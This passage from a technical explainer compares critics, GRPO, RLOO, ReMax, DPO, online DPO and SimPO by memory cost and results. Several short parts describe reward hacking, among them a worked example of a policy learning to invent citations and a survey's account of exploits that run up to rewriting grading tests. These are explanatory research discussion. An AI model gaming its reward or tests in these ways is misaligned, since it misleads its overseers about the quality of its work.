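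The critic is also hard to train well. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, notes that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it difficult for the critic to learn accurate predictions for the others. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics can tell responses apart but fail to track how the value changes within a response.

A critic with that flaw adds little. If it had predicted 0.5 before each of the three tokens in the example, the advantages would have been 0.451, 0.475 and 0.5. That is nearly equal credit for every token, which a method without a critic can provide with less memory.

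### Smaller critics and value heads

One way to save memory is to use a smaller critic. *HiPER* (2026) argues that predicting a number is much simpler than generating text, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter agent with a moderately smaller critic remained competitive on simulated household tasks.

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) paired an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The policy improved on its starting point but fell short of PPO with a full-size critic. Averaging the predictions of two small critics barely helped, because they started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so their predictions were nearly the same. Liu and colleagues then trained each critic on a different half of the responses to every prompt. With this split and some changes to the policy's loss, policies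 of 8 and 14 billion parameters trained with the small critics outperformed those trained using PPO with a full-size critic by about 3%.

They report 20% lower peak memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, replacing a 14-billion-parameter critic with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics would reduce the combined model states of the policy and critics from 448 to 278 GB, or 38%. The measured saving is smaller, probably because peak memory also includes activations and other temporary data.

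Extra information can make up for a critic's small size. The critic is used only during training, so it can be given information the policy doesn't get, such as the reference solution to a math problem. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gave small critics privileged information of this general kind. Their predictions accounted for 63% to 66% of the variation in returns, compared with 45% to 56% for ordinary critics as large as the policy.

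A value head replaces the separate critic with a small output layer on the policy that predicts the reward from the policy's internal states. For Llama 3 8B, a single-layer head would have about 4,096 weights and take up 66 KB in training. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that policies' internal states contain usable information about the coming reward, across several domains and model sizes. Because the head shares the policy's weights, its loss may interfere with what the policy is learning if it is allowed to change them. Otherwise, the head is limited to the information those states already contain.

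### GRPO, RLOO and ReMax

Most recent reinforcement learning for language models uses no critic. According to *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the dominant method instead computes the baseline from several responses to the same prompt.

GRPO works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores each response.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
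4. Every token in a response gets the resulting number as its advantage.
5. The policy is updated with PPO's clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty added to the loss.

Suppose four responses to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

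Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses earn the same reward. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one successful response gets an advantage of 1.73. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division to avoid this bias, which reduces that advantage to 0.75. Lambert warns that omitting the division also weakens the signal from hard questions that the policy rarely answers correctly.

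REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, that average is 1/3 for each success and 2/3 for each failure, so the advantages are +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67. The gradient estimate is unbiased because a response's own reward is not part of its baseline. Lambert shows that RLOO advantages equal Dr. GRPO advantages multiplied by a constant, which is 4/3 for a group of four. Ahmadian and colleagues also dropped PPO's clipping and treated the whole response as a single action.

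ReMax needs only one comparison response. The policy writes one response by sampling and another by always choosing the most likely token. The reward model scores both, and the difference is the advantage. If the sampled response scores 0.8 and the other 0.5, every token in the sampled response gets an advantage of +0.3. The second response is only a baseline, and the policy does not train on it.

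| Method | Baseline | Responses per prompt in the original paper | Credit within a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | critic's prediction at each token | 1 is enough | differs by token |
| GRPO | average of the group | 64 | same for every token |
| RLOO | average of the other responses | 2 or 4 | same for every token |
| ReMax | score of the most-likely-token response | 2 | same for every token |

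Because these methods give every token in a response equal credit, they reinforce any pointless detour in a correct solution along with the useful steps. Only comparison with many other responses can cancel this error. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, but this version requires a reward model trained to judge steps.

### What the savings cost in samples

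Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on four 80 GB GPUs and recorded the largest batch that fit, with and without offloading the optimizer data to main memory.

| Method | Largest batch without offloading | Largest batch with offloading | Shortest time for one pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | out of memory | 112 | 2.9 hours |
| ReMax | 96 | 152 | 1.8 hours |
| DPO | 96 | not reported | 1.4 hours |

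ReMax, an online reinforcement learning method without a critic, fit the same batch size as DPO on the same hardware, even though it also had to keep a reward model in memory.

In exchange, ReMax has to generate more text. With offloading on, generation took 10.4 seconds per iteration compared with PPO's 4.7, while the training step fell from 24.6 seconds to 14.0. This saved time overall for responses of a few hundred tokens, but the tradeoff is worse when each response is a long session of tool use. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on agents that work in a computer terminal, generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's computing time.

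### Whether removing the critic changes the results

Ahmadian and colleagues made the strongest case against the critic in preference training. They trained a Llama model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with the dataset's preferred answers. RLOO with four responses per prompt won 64.1% of comparisons, DPO won 61.9%, and PPO won 32.0%. But PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so this PPO run may have gone badly.

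Li and colleagues' results support that reading. In an early version of their paper, they trained Llama 2 7B on the same kind of data with both PPO and ReMax. Both methods reached an average reward of 5.13, but ReMax's responses averaged 178 tokens, 35% more than PPO's 132. Two methods can therefore reach the same average reward and still produce models that behave differently.

Wei and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They held the policy's objective fixed and changed only how the advantages were computed. On math problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On terminal tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller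 batch sizes, and the methods tied at a batch size of 2,048.

They explain the crossover with a formula for how closely a batch's gradient points in the right direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the accuracy the method would reach with unlimited samples. A critic lowers the noise, but its errors can also lower $c$, and a larger batch cannot fix that. As an invented example, suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. At a batch of 16, PPO's accuracy is 0.30 and GRPO's is 0.20. At 1,024, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. The two are equal at a batch of about 433. Longer tasks add noise and raise the batch size GRPO needs to overtake PPO. On a simulated pendulum, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch of 4 when episodes lasted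 5 actions, but needed a batch of 65,536 when they lasted 200.

A critic can save computation, but it requires memory that a group with few GPUs may not have. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. GRPO can build up a large batch in small pieces, so it fits on less hardware but takes longer. An ordinary critic might do less well than these results suggest, because Wei and colleagues' critics had access to reference solutions or grading tests, and the terminal results come from a single training run per setting.

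*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also states that methods with a critic learn more from each sample. Liu and colleagues beat GRPO on math benchmarks using small critics.

### Task scores and alignment-relevant behavior

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons judge models by correct answers and completed tasks. The earlier work on preference data also measures win rates, response length and fluency. Neither group of results shows whether a model trained without a critic becomes more sycophantic than one trained with a critic, or whether it exploits the same flaws in a reward model.

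In theory, removing the critic should change behavior less than switching to DPO does. The policy still trains on its own responses, the same reward model can score them, and a valid baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which does change the average gradient. If one response in a group of 64 exploits a flaw in the reward model and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, its advantage is 7.9, compared with 0.98 without the division. GRPO might therefore learn rare exploits faster than PPO, but Wei, Liu, Ahmadian, Li and their colleagues did not test this.

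Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while actual quality falls. Li and colleagues observed it with ReMax. They trained a Mistral 7B model against a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and its win rate on a set of general instructions rose from 92.78% to 94.78% with 20,000 prompts, then fell to 92.80% with 40,000. They lacked the computing resources to run PPO in the same setting, so it is unclear whether a critic would have made a difference.

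## The reward model and live sampling, and how DPO removes both

GRPO, RLOO and ReMax don't use a critic, but they still train on responses the policy generates during training, so they need a way to generate text quickly and a way to score it. At 8 billion parameters, with a learned reward model, generation and scoring together take about 49 GB of memory. DPO needs neither during training because its dataset already contains the responses and the judgments of which is better.

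### Scoring new responses

PPO samples responses that no person has compared, so it needs a reward model to score them. The frozen reward model takes 16 GB, but it doesn't have to stay on the GPU all the time.

According to Lambert's *Lecture 4*, a PPO trainer computes and stores the following once per batch: the tokens, the log-probabilities from the policy and the reference model, the critic's predictions and the rewards. During the update, it recomputes only the policy's log-probabilities and the critic's predictions. For 64 responses of 2,048 tokens, the stored values take up about 3 MB. The trainer can therefore remove the reward model from the GPU once it has scored the batch, but it must copy the model's 16 GB back for the next one.

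### Generation memory and sleep mode

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier text at every step, the model stores two sets of numbers per token in each layer, called keys and values. This store is the key-value (KV) cache. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. In 16 bits, one token takes

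$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

The cache for a batch of 64 responses of 2,048 tokens each takes up about 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights. It grows in proportion to the number and length of the responses, so generating fewer at a time saves memory but takes longer.

Training software generates text slowly, so online trainers often use an inference engine such as vLLM, an open-source program for running language models quickly. The engine keeps its own copy of the policy's weights, which takes another 16 GB, and the trainer has to send it new weights as the policy changes. vLLM's *Sleep Mode Guide* notes that generation and training may divide the model among processors in different ways, which makes it awkward to share a single copy. A trainer can instead generate text with its own copy. If that copy is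 split across GPUs, Hugging Face's software gathers the weights on one GPU. Users can turn this off to save memory, but generation may then be slower.

The engine's weights and cache together take 33 GB and sit idle while the policy trains. Sleep mode frees this memory between rounds of generation. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation describes two levels. Level 1 moves the weights to main memory, and level 2 discards them. Level 2 suits reinforcement learning because the trainer is about to send new weights anyway.

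Both levels discard the cache by default, although Hugging Face describes it as moving to main memory along with the weights. A saved cache would be useless after an update because the old weights produced it. The engine can also wake in two stages. It first makes room for the weights, then makes room for the cache once the new weights have arrived, so the cache doesn't take up space during the transfer. Waking the engine adds some delay to each round.

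Sleep mode lowers the peak because generation and training no longer need their temporary memory at the same time. Suppose PPO holds 288 GB of model states and needs 40 GB for activations and logits during the update. The peak is 361 GB if the engine stays awake throughout and 328 GB if it sleeps during the update.

Larger groups often run generation on separate GPUs. Lambert describes systems in which one set of GPUs generates responses while another trains, with weights passing between them periodically. Neither set has to wait for the other, but the responses come from a policy one or more steps out of date.

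### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO removes the reward model through algebra. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective that PPO maximizes, the reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where the sum covers every possible response. The derivation first finds the policy that maximizes this quantity. Define

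$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving the definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

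$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

As an example, take a prompt with three possible responses and set $\beta$ to 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
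|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.360 | −0.329 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.587 | 0.671 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.053 | −1.329 |

The fourth column sums to 3.776, which is $Z(x)$. A real prompt has too many possible responses to sum over. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about $10^{51}$ sequences of only ten tokens, so nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly.

The next step runs the formula backward and writes the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

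$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, adding $\log Z(x) = 1.329$ to each entry in the last column recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0. The unknown $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

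The last step replaces the unknown optimal policy with the one in training and adjusts its weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

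This is the reward model's loss with $s_\theta$ in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call $s_\theta$ the implicit reward. It needs no separate network, and the loss uses only the responses in the dataset, so training doesn't require a reward model, an inference engine or a KV cache.

### What the loss does to a pair

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowers the rejected response's from −42 to −45. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the chosen response's implicit reward is now higher than the rejected one's by 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.474.

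The gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{lead})$, which is 0.38 in this example and 0.88 for a pair in which the rejected response is ahead by 2. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

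Because only the difference matters, the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. If the two log-probabilities drop to −45 and −60, the lead grows to 1.3 and the loss shrinks to 0.241, even though the policy is now less likely to write either response. Hugging Face says that in practice DPO typically suppresses rejected responses more than it promotes chosen ones. The probability taken from both responses goes to others, and the loss does not determine which.

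### The assumptions behind the equivalence

DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy only if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function. The reference model also has to give some probability to every response that matters. The policy has to be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and training has to reach it. Finally, there have to be enough preference pairs to determine the reward of every response the policy might write, up to a constant for each prompt.

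PPO's reward model also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption, so both PPO and DPO are affected if it fails. The two methods differ in their need for enough data. A real dataset has only a few responses per prompt, often just two, and contains no information about the other possible responses. With a single label per pair, the loss also has no minimum, because increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses always lowers it.

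*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong, with three possible responses and a dataset of one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of DPO's solutions | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

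Any policy that never gives the second response minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives the third response 90% of the time. PPO cannot reach that policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy samples and becomes infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that every policy PPO can reach with a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimizes the DPO loss, but that not every policy that minimizes the DPO loss can be reached this way.

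The zero in the example is artificial, since language models give every response some probability. Xu and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem when they trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low.

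Mismatched data make the problem worse, because the derivation works best when the preference pairs come from the reference model itself. If they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference model.

### The 2023 and 2024 comparisons

In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's won 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the tasks were short.

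Xu and colleagues found the opposite with a more carefully tuned PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset that labels responses for both safety and helpfulness, and scored the results with separate evaluation models. The helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
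| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after the same SFT | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

The extra SFT brought the reference model closer to the data and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points, which fits the theory. Iterative DPO, which trains each round on new responses from the current model, matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful than PPO.

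The gap was widest in programming. On competition problems, Xu and colleagues had a 34-billion-parameter model write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten of them. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, and the PPO model solved 22.4%. The iterative DPO model solved 3.2%. The DPO model solved none and often wrote meaningless code.

PPO's lead over DPO depended on tuning. With batches of 64 and without advantage normalization, PPO reduced the pass rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalization, larger batches and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. A comparison in which PPO performs worse than DPO may therefore have used a poorly tuned version of PPO.

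Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, made the closest comparison of the two methods on equal data. They used both methods to train an instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets. DPO trained on the preference pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and sampled responses to the same prompts. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO.

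| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average over five datasets |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The safety difference comes almost entirely from one dataset. Training on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average. The same preference pairs can reduce safety more with one method than with the other, even when the overall averages are close.

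Ivison and colleagues also report that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on math problems when the prompt contained no examples of such reasoning. The choice of data affected overall scores more than the choice of algorithm did. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one increases the memory needed for its frozen weights from 26 to 140 GB, but it raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on grade-school math rose from 53% to 58%. A group short of memory therefore loses little by keeping the reward model small, at least on these benchmarks.

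### Isolating the effect of live sampling

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their responses come from, so comparing them does not show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, changed only the source of the responses. They used the loss from IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever wider one.

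An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabeled four public datasets in place of human raters. The offline runs trained 770-million-parameter policies on the relabeled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled pairs of responses that the policy had just generated. Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so neither method could do better just by moving further from it.

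Online training gave better results on all four datasets at most levels of KL divergence, and its best results were better too. The online policies had no additional human information, since their preference model had learned from the same pairs. Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every response from an online run, shuffled the order and trained offline on the result. This barely helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it nearly closed the gap. Light shuffling did no harm.
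- **Better responses.** They built an offline dataset from the strong final policy of an online run. The offline policy improved only slightly on the SFT model.
- **Better ranking of pairs.** Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50%. The offline policies were better judges but worse writers.

Data resembling the starting policy's own responses did help offline training. Responses seem most useful when they are close to what the policy would currently write, because the loss then changes the probability of responses the policy actually gives. The policies were small by current standards, but the gap persisted when Tang and colleagues used larger ones.

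### Online and iterative DPO

The DPO loss works with any preference pairs, including pairs generated during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO as a loop in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the trainer uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. After a DPO update, the process repeats with new responses. Iterative DPO instead generates a large set of pairs and trains on all of them before generating more.

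In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared DPO runs ranging from fully offline to fully online on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied the number of updates between transfers of the policy's weights to the inference engine. Online DPO transferred them after every update, and offline DPO never did. The offline pairs came from the starting model, and their labels came from the same source as in the other runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of how recent the responses were. A program checked answers in the math runs, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses in the chat runs.

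| Method | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9% | not used | not used |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | not used | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
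| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers a model's responses to a baseline's. Online DPO and GRPO each scored highest on one of these chat benchmarks, and their math scores differed by less than the margin of error. Offline DPO was well behind both. The source of the training responses mattered more than whether the loss came from DPO or reinforcement learning.

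Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the results don't show whether that division changes behavior. On math, refreshing the weights every 100 updates worked well, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old responses work nearly as well as new ones. In the chat runs, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use, possibly because 32 updates already covered all the prompts.

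Adding live sampling to DPO uses up most of the memory that DPO had saved. The table below assumes 8-billion-parameter models and a cache for 64 responses, and leaves out activations and logits.

| Method | Model states | Engine weights and KV cache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 288 GB | 33 GB | 321 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | 160 GB | 33 GB | 193 GB |
| Online DPO with a reward model | 160 GB | 33 GB | 193 GB |
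| Iterative DPO, one phase at a time | 144 GB | none while training | 144 GB |
| Offline DPO | 144 GB | none | 144 GB |

Online DPO holds the same models as GRPO, so it saves no memory on model states. But it trains on only two responses per prompt, and Lanchantin and colleagues say its training step therefore needs less memory than GRPO's, which uses larger groups.

Iterative DPO avoids the extra memory if the phases run separately. A researcher can generate all the responses for a round, which takes 33 GB, then unload the engine and score them with the reward model, which takes 16 GB. DPO training starts after that and takes 144 GB. The peak is no higher than for offline DPO, but generating responses and loading models between rounds takes extra time. However, Xu and colleagues found that four rounds were enough for safety but not for helpfulness, and that iterative DPO made their programming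 models worse.

### Reward over-optimization

A reward model's score can keep rising while quality falls, because the model learned from a limited set of comparisons and makes mistakes on unfamiliar text. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second, imperfect reward model on the gold model's labels, then recorded the gold score as they optimized a policy against the imperfect model.

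For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, quality is highest at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting level at about 148.

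PPO encounters these errors by sampling responses from the policy. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to any response that cites a source, even a made-up one, and the policy invents a source once in 500 responses. Over 31,000 prompts, PPO would sample about 62 such responses at the initial rate. Each one makes the behavior more likely, so later batches contain more of it. The preference pairs used to train the reward model may contain no invented sources.

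Offline DPO doesn't search for such errors, but it can still learn misleading patterns from its preference pairs. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, the model can easily reduce the loss by favoring length. The model can also drift toward responses absent from the data, as in Xu and colleagues' example, but no score steers it toward a particular flaw.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether offline methods also over-optimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

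With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Runs that allowed more movement often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as that curve.

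Length explained part of the decline. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference, relied more on length when assigning implicit rewards. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization, so the models must have been exploiting other patterns too.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that neither the loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted the win rate among models of the same size. Falling probabilities for the chosen responses did not reliably indicate worse performance either, because performance at first improved as they fell and then declined. A researcher using DPO therefore has to generate and judge responses from several checkpoints to know when to stop training.

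In Tang and colleagues' experiments, online and offline policies both improved and then declined, but the online ones reached a higher peak. The online preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from its training data, which partly explains the later decline.

Adding live sampling to DPO brings back the kind of over-optimization seen in PPO. Lanchantin and colleagues trained online against a reward model that favored long answers, updating the sampling weights after every training step or every few steps, and responses grew longer. They therefore chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together, with a program checking the math, raised it to 57.3% and improved scores on both chat benchmarks compared with training on chat alone.

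In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to strong optimization against a simplified measure of what people want, and say that both reinforcement learning and DPO optimize this way. Their survey sorts the exploits into levels, from padding answers to rewriting the tests that grade a program.

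## The reference model, and how SimPO and ORPO do without it

At 8 billion parameters, the reference model accounts for 16 of the 144 GB that offline DPO needs for its model states. A researcher can save that memory without changing the DPO loss by running the reference model over the dataset before training, storing its log-probabilities and unloading the model. SimPO and ORPO save the same memory with losses that have no reference term, so they train the policy toward a different goal.

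### What the reference model does in PPO and DPO

In PPO, the KL penalty sets how much extra reward a response needs before the policy will favor it over text that is more likely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary response a log-probability of −50 and a strange one −80. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the strange response needs 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 more points of reward before the best policy writes both equally often. If the reward model overrates the strange response by half a point, the policy will almost never write it, but the penalty is too weak to prevent it if the error is three points.

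*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists three benefits of the penalty: it stabilizes the updates, limits drift from the supervised model and preserves general capabilities.

In DPO, the reference model sets a starting point for each preference pair. Rearranging the DPO loss shows that the chosen response's lead is

$$\beta\Big(\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

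The second bracket is a fixed number for each pair that measures how strongly the reference model already favored the chosen response. Subtracting it leaves only the preference the policy has added since. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes this number as a margin that adapts to each pair. The subtraction also removes much of the effect of length, because a long response has a low log-probability under both models.

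DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in the dataset, so its constraint is looser than PPO's penalty, which applies to whatever the policy writes.

### Computing the reference log-probabilities once

The reference model's weights and the responses in an offline dataset never change, so the model assigns those responses the same log-probabilities every time. A standard trainer recomputes them anyway. The example code in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* runs the reference model without gradients on every batch, alongside the policy.

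DPO needs only two of these numbers per pair, one for each response. For 60,000 pairs stored in 32 bits, they take up

$$60{,}000 \times 2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 480{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or less than half a megabyte, compared with 16 GB for the model that produced them. In TRL, an option called `precompute_ref_log_probs` makes one pass over the dataset before training and stores the results. Hugging Face leaves it off by default. The pass can use larger batches than training does, since it computes no gradients.

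Hugging Face lists three settings in which the option does not work:

- **Streaming datasets.** The trainer reads these piece by piece, so it has no complete dataset to process in advance.
- **A reference model that changes during training.** TRL can update the reference model every 512 steps by mixing in 60% of the current policy's weights. Each update would make the stored numbers wrong.
- **The Liger version of the DPO loss.** This is a limit of the software, since nothing in the mathematics prevents the combination.

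The last restriction forces a choice between two ways of saving memory. At TRL's default settings, each GPU processes eight pairs of up to 1,024 tokens per response. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the policy's logits for that batch take up 8.4 GB in 32 bits. On a single GPU, the reference model takes up more, at 16 GB. Splitting its weights across eight GPUs reduces that to 2 GB on each, so the chunked Liger loss saves more.

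The stored numbers are also valid only for the exact text the reference model processed. If a researcher changes the prompt format or the maximum length, the trainer has to compute them again.

A less thorough option, described in Hugging Face's *Training customization* guide, is to load the reference model in 8-bit form. This halves the model's memory to 8 GB and works with streaming data, but it introduces small rounding errors into the log-probabilities.

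PPO cannot compute the reference log-probabilities in advance, because the policy generates the responses during training. Like the reward model, the reference model can be moved off the GPU during the update, but it has to be loaded again for each new batch. Online DPO has the same problem. Iterative DPO can compute the log-probabilities once per round, after generating that round's responses.

### The SimPO loss

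*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) gives two reasons for dropping the reference model. Keeping it takes extra memory and computation, and it makes training optimize something different from what matters in use. DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but a deployed policy generates text from its own probabilities alone.

SimPO therefore scores a response by its average log-probability per token. With $|y|$ as the number of tokens, the loss for a pair is

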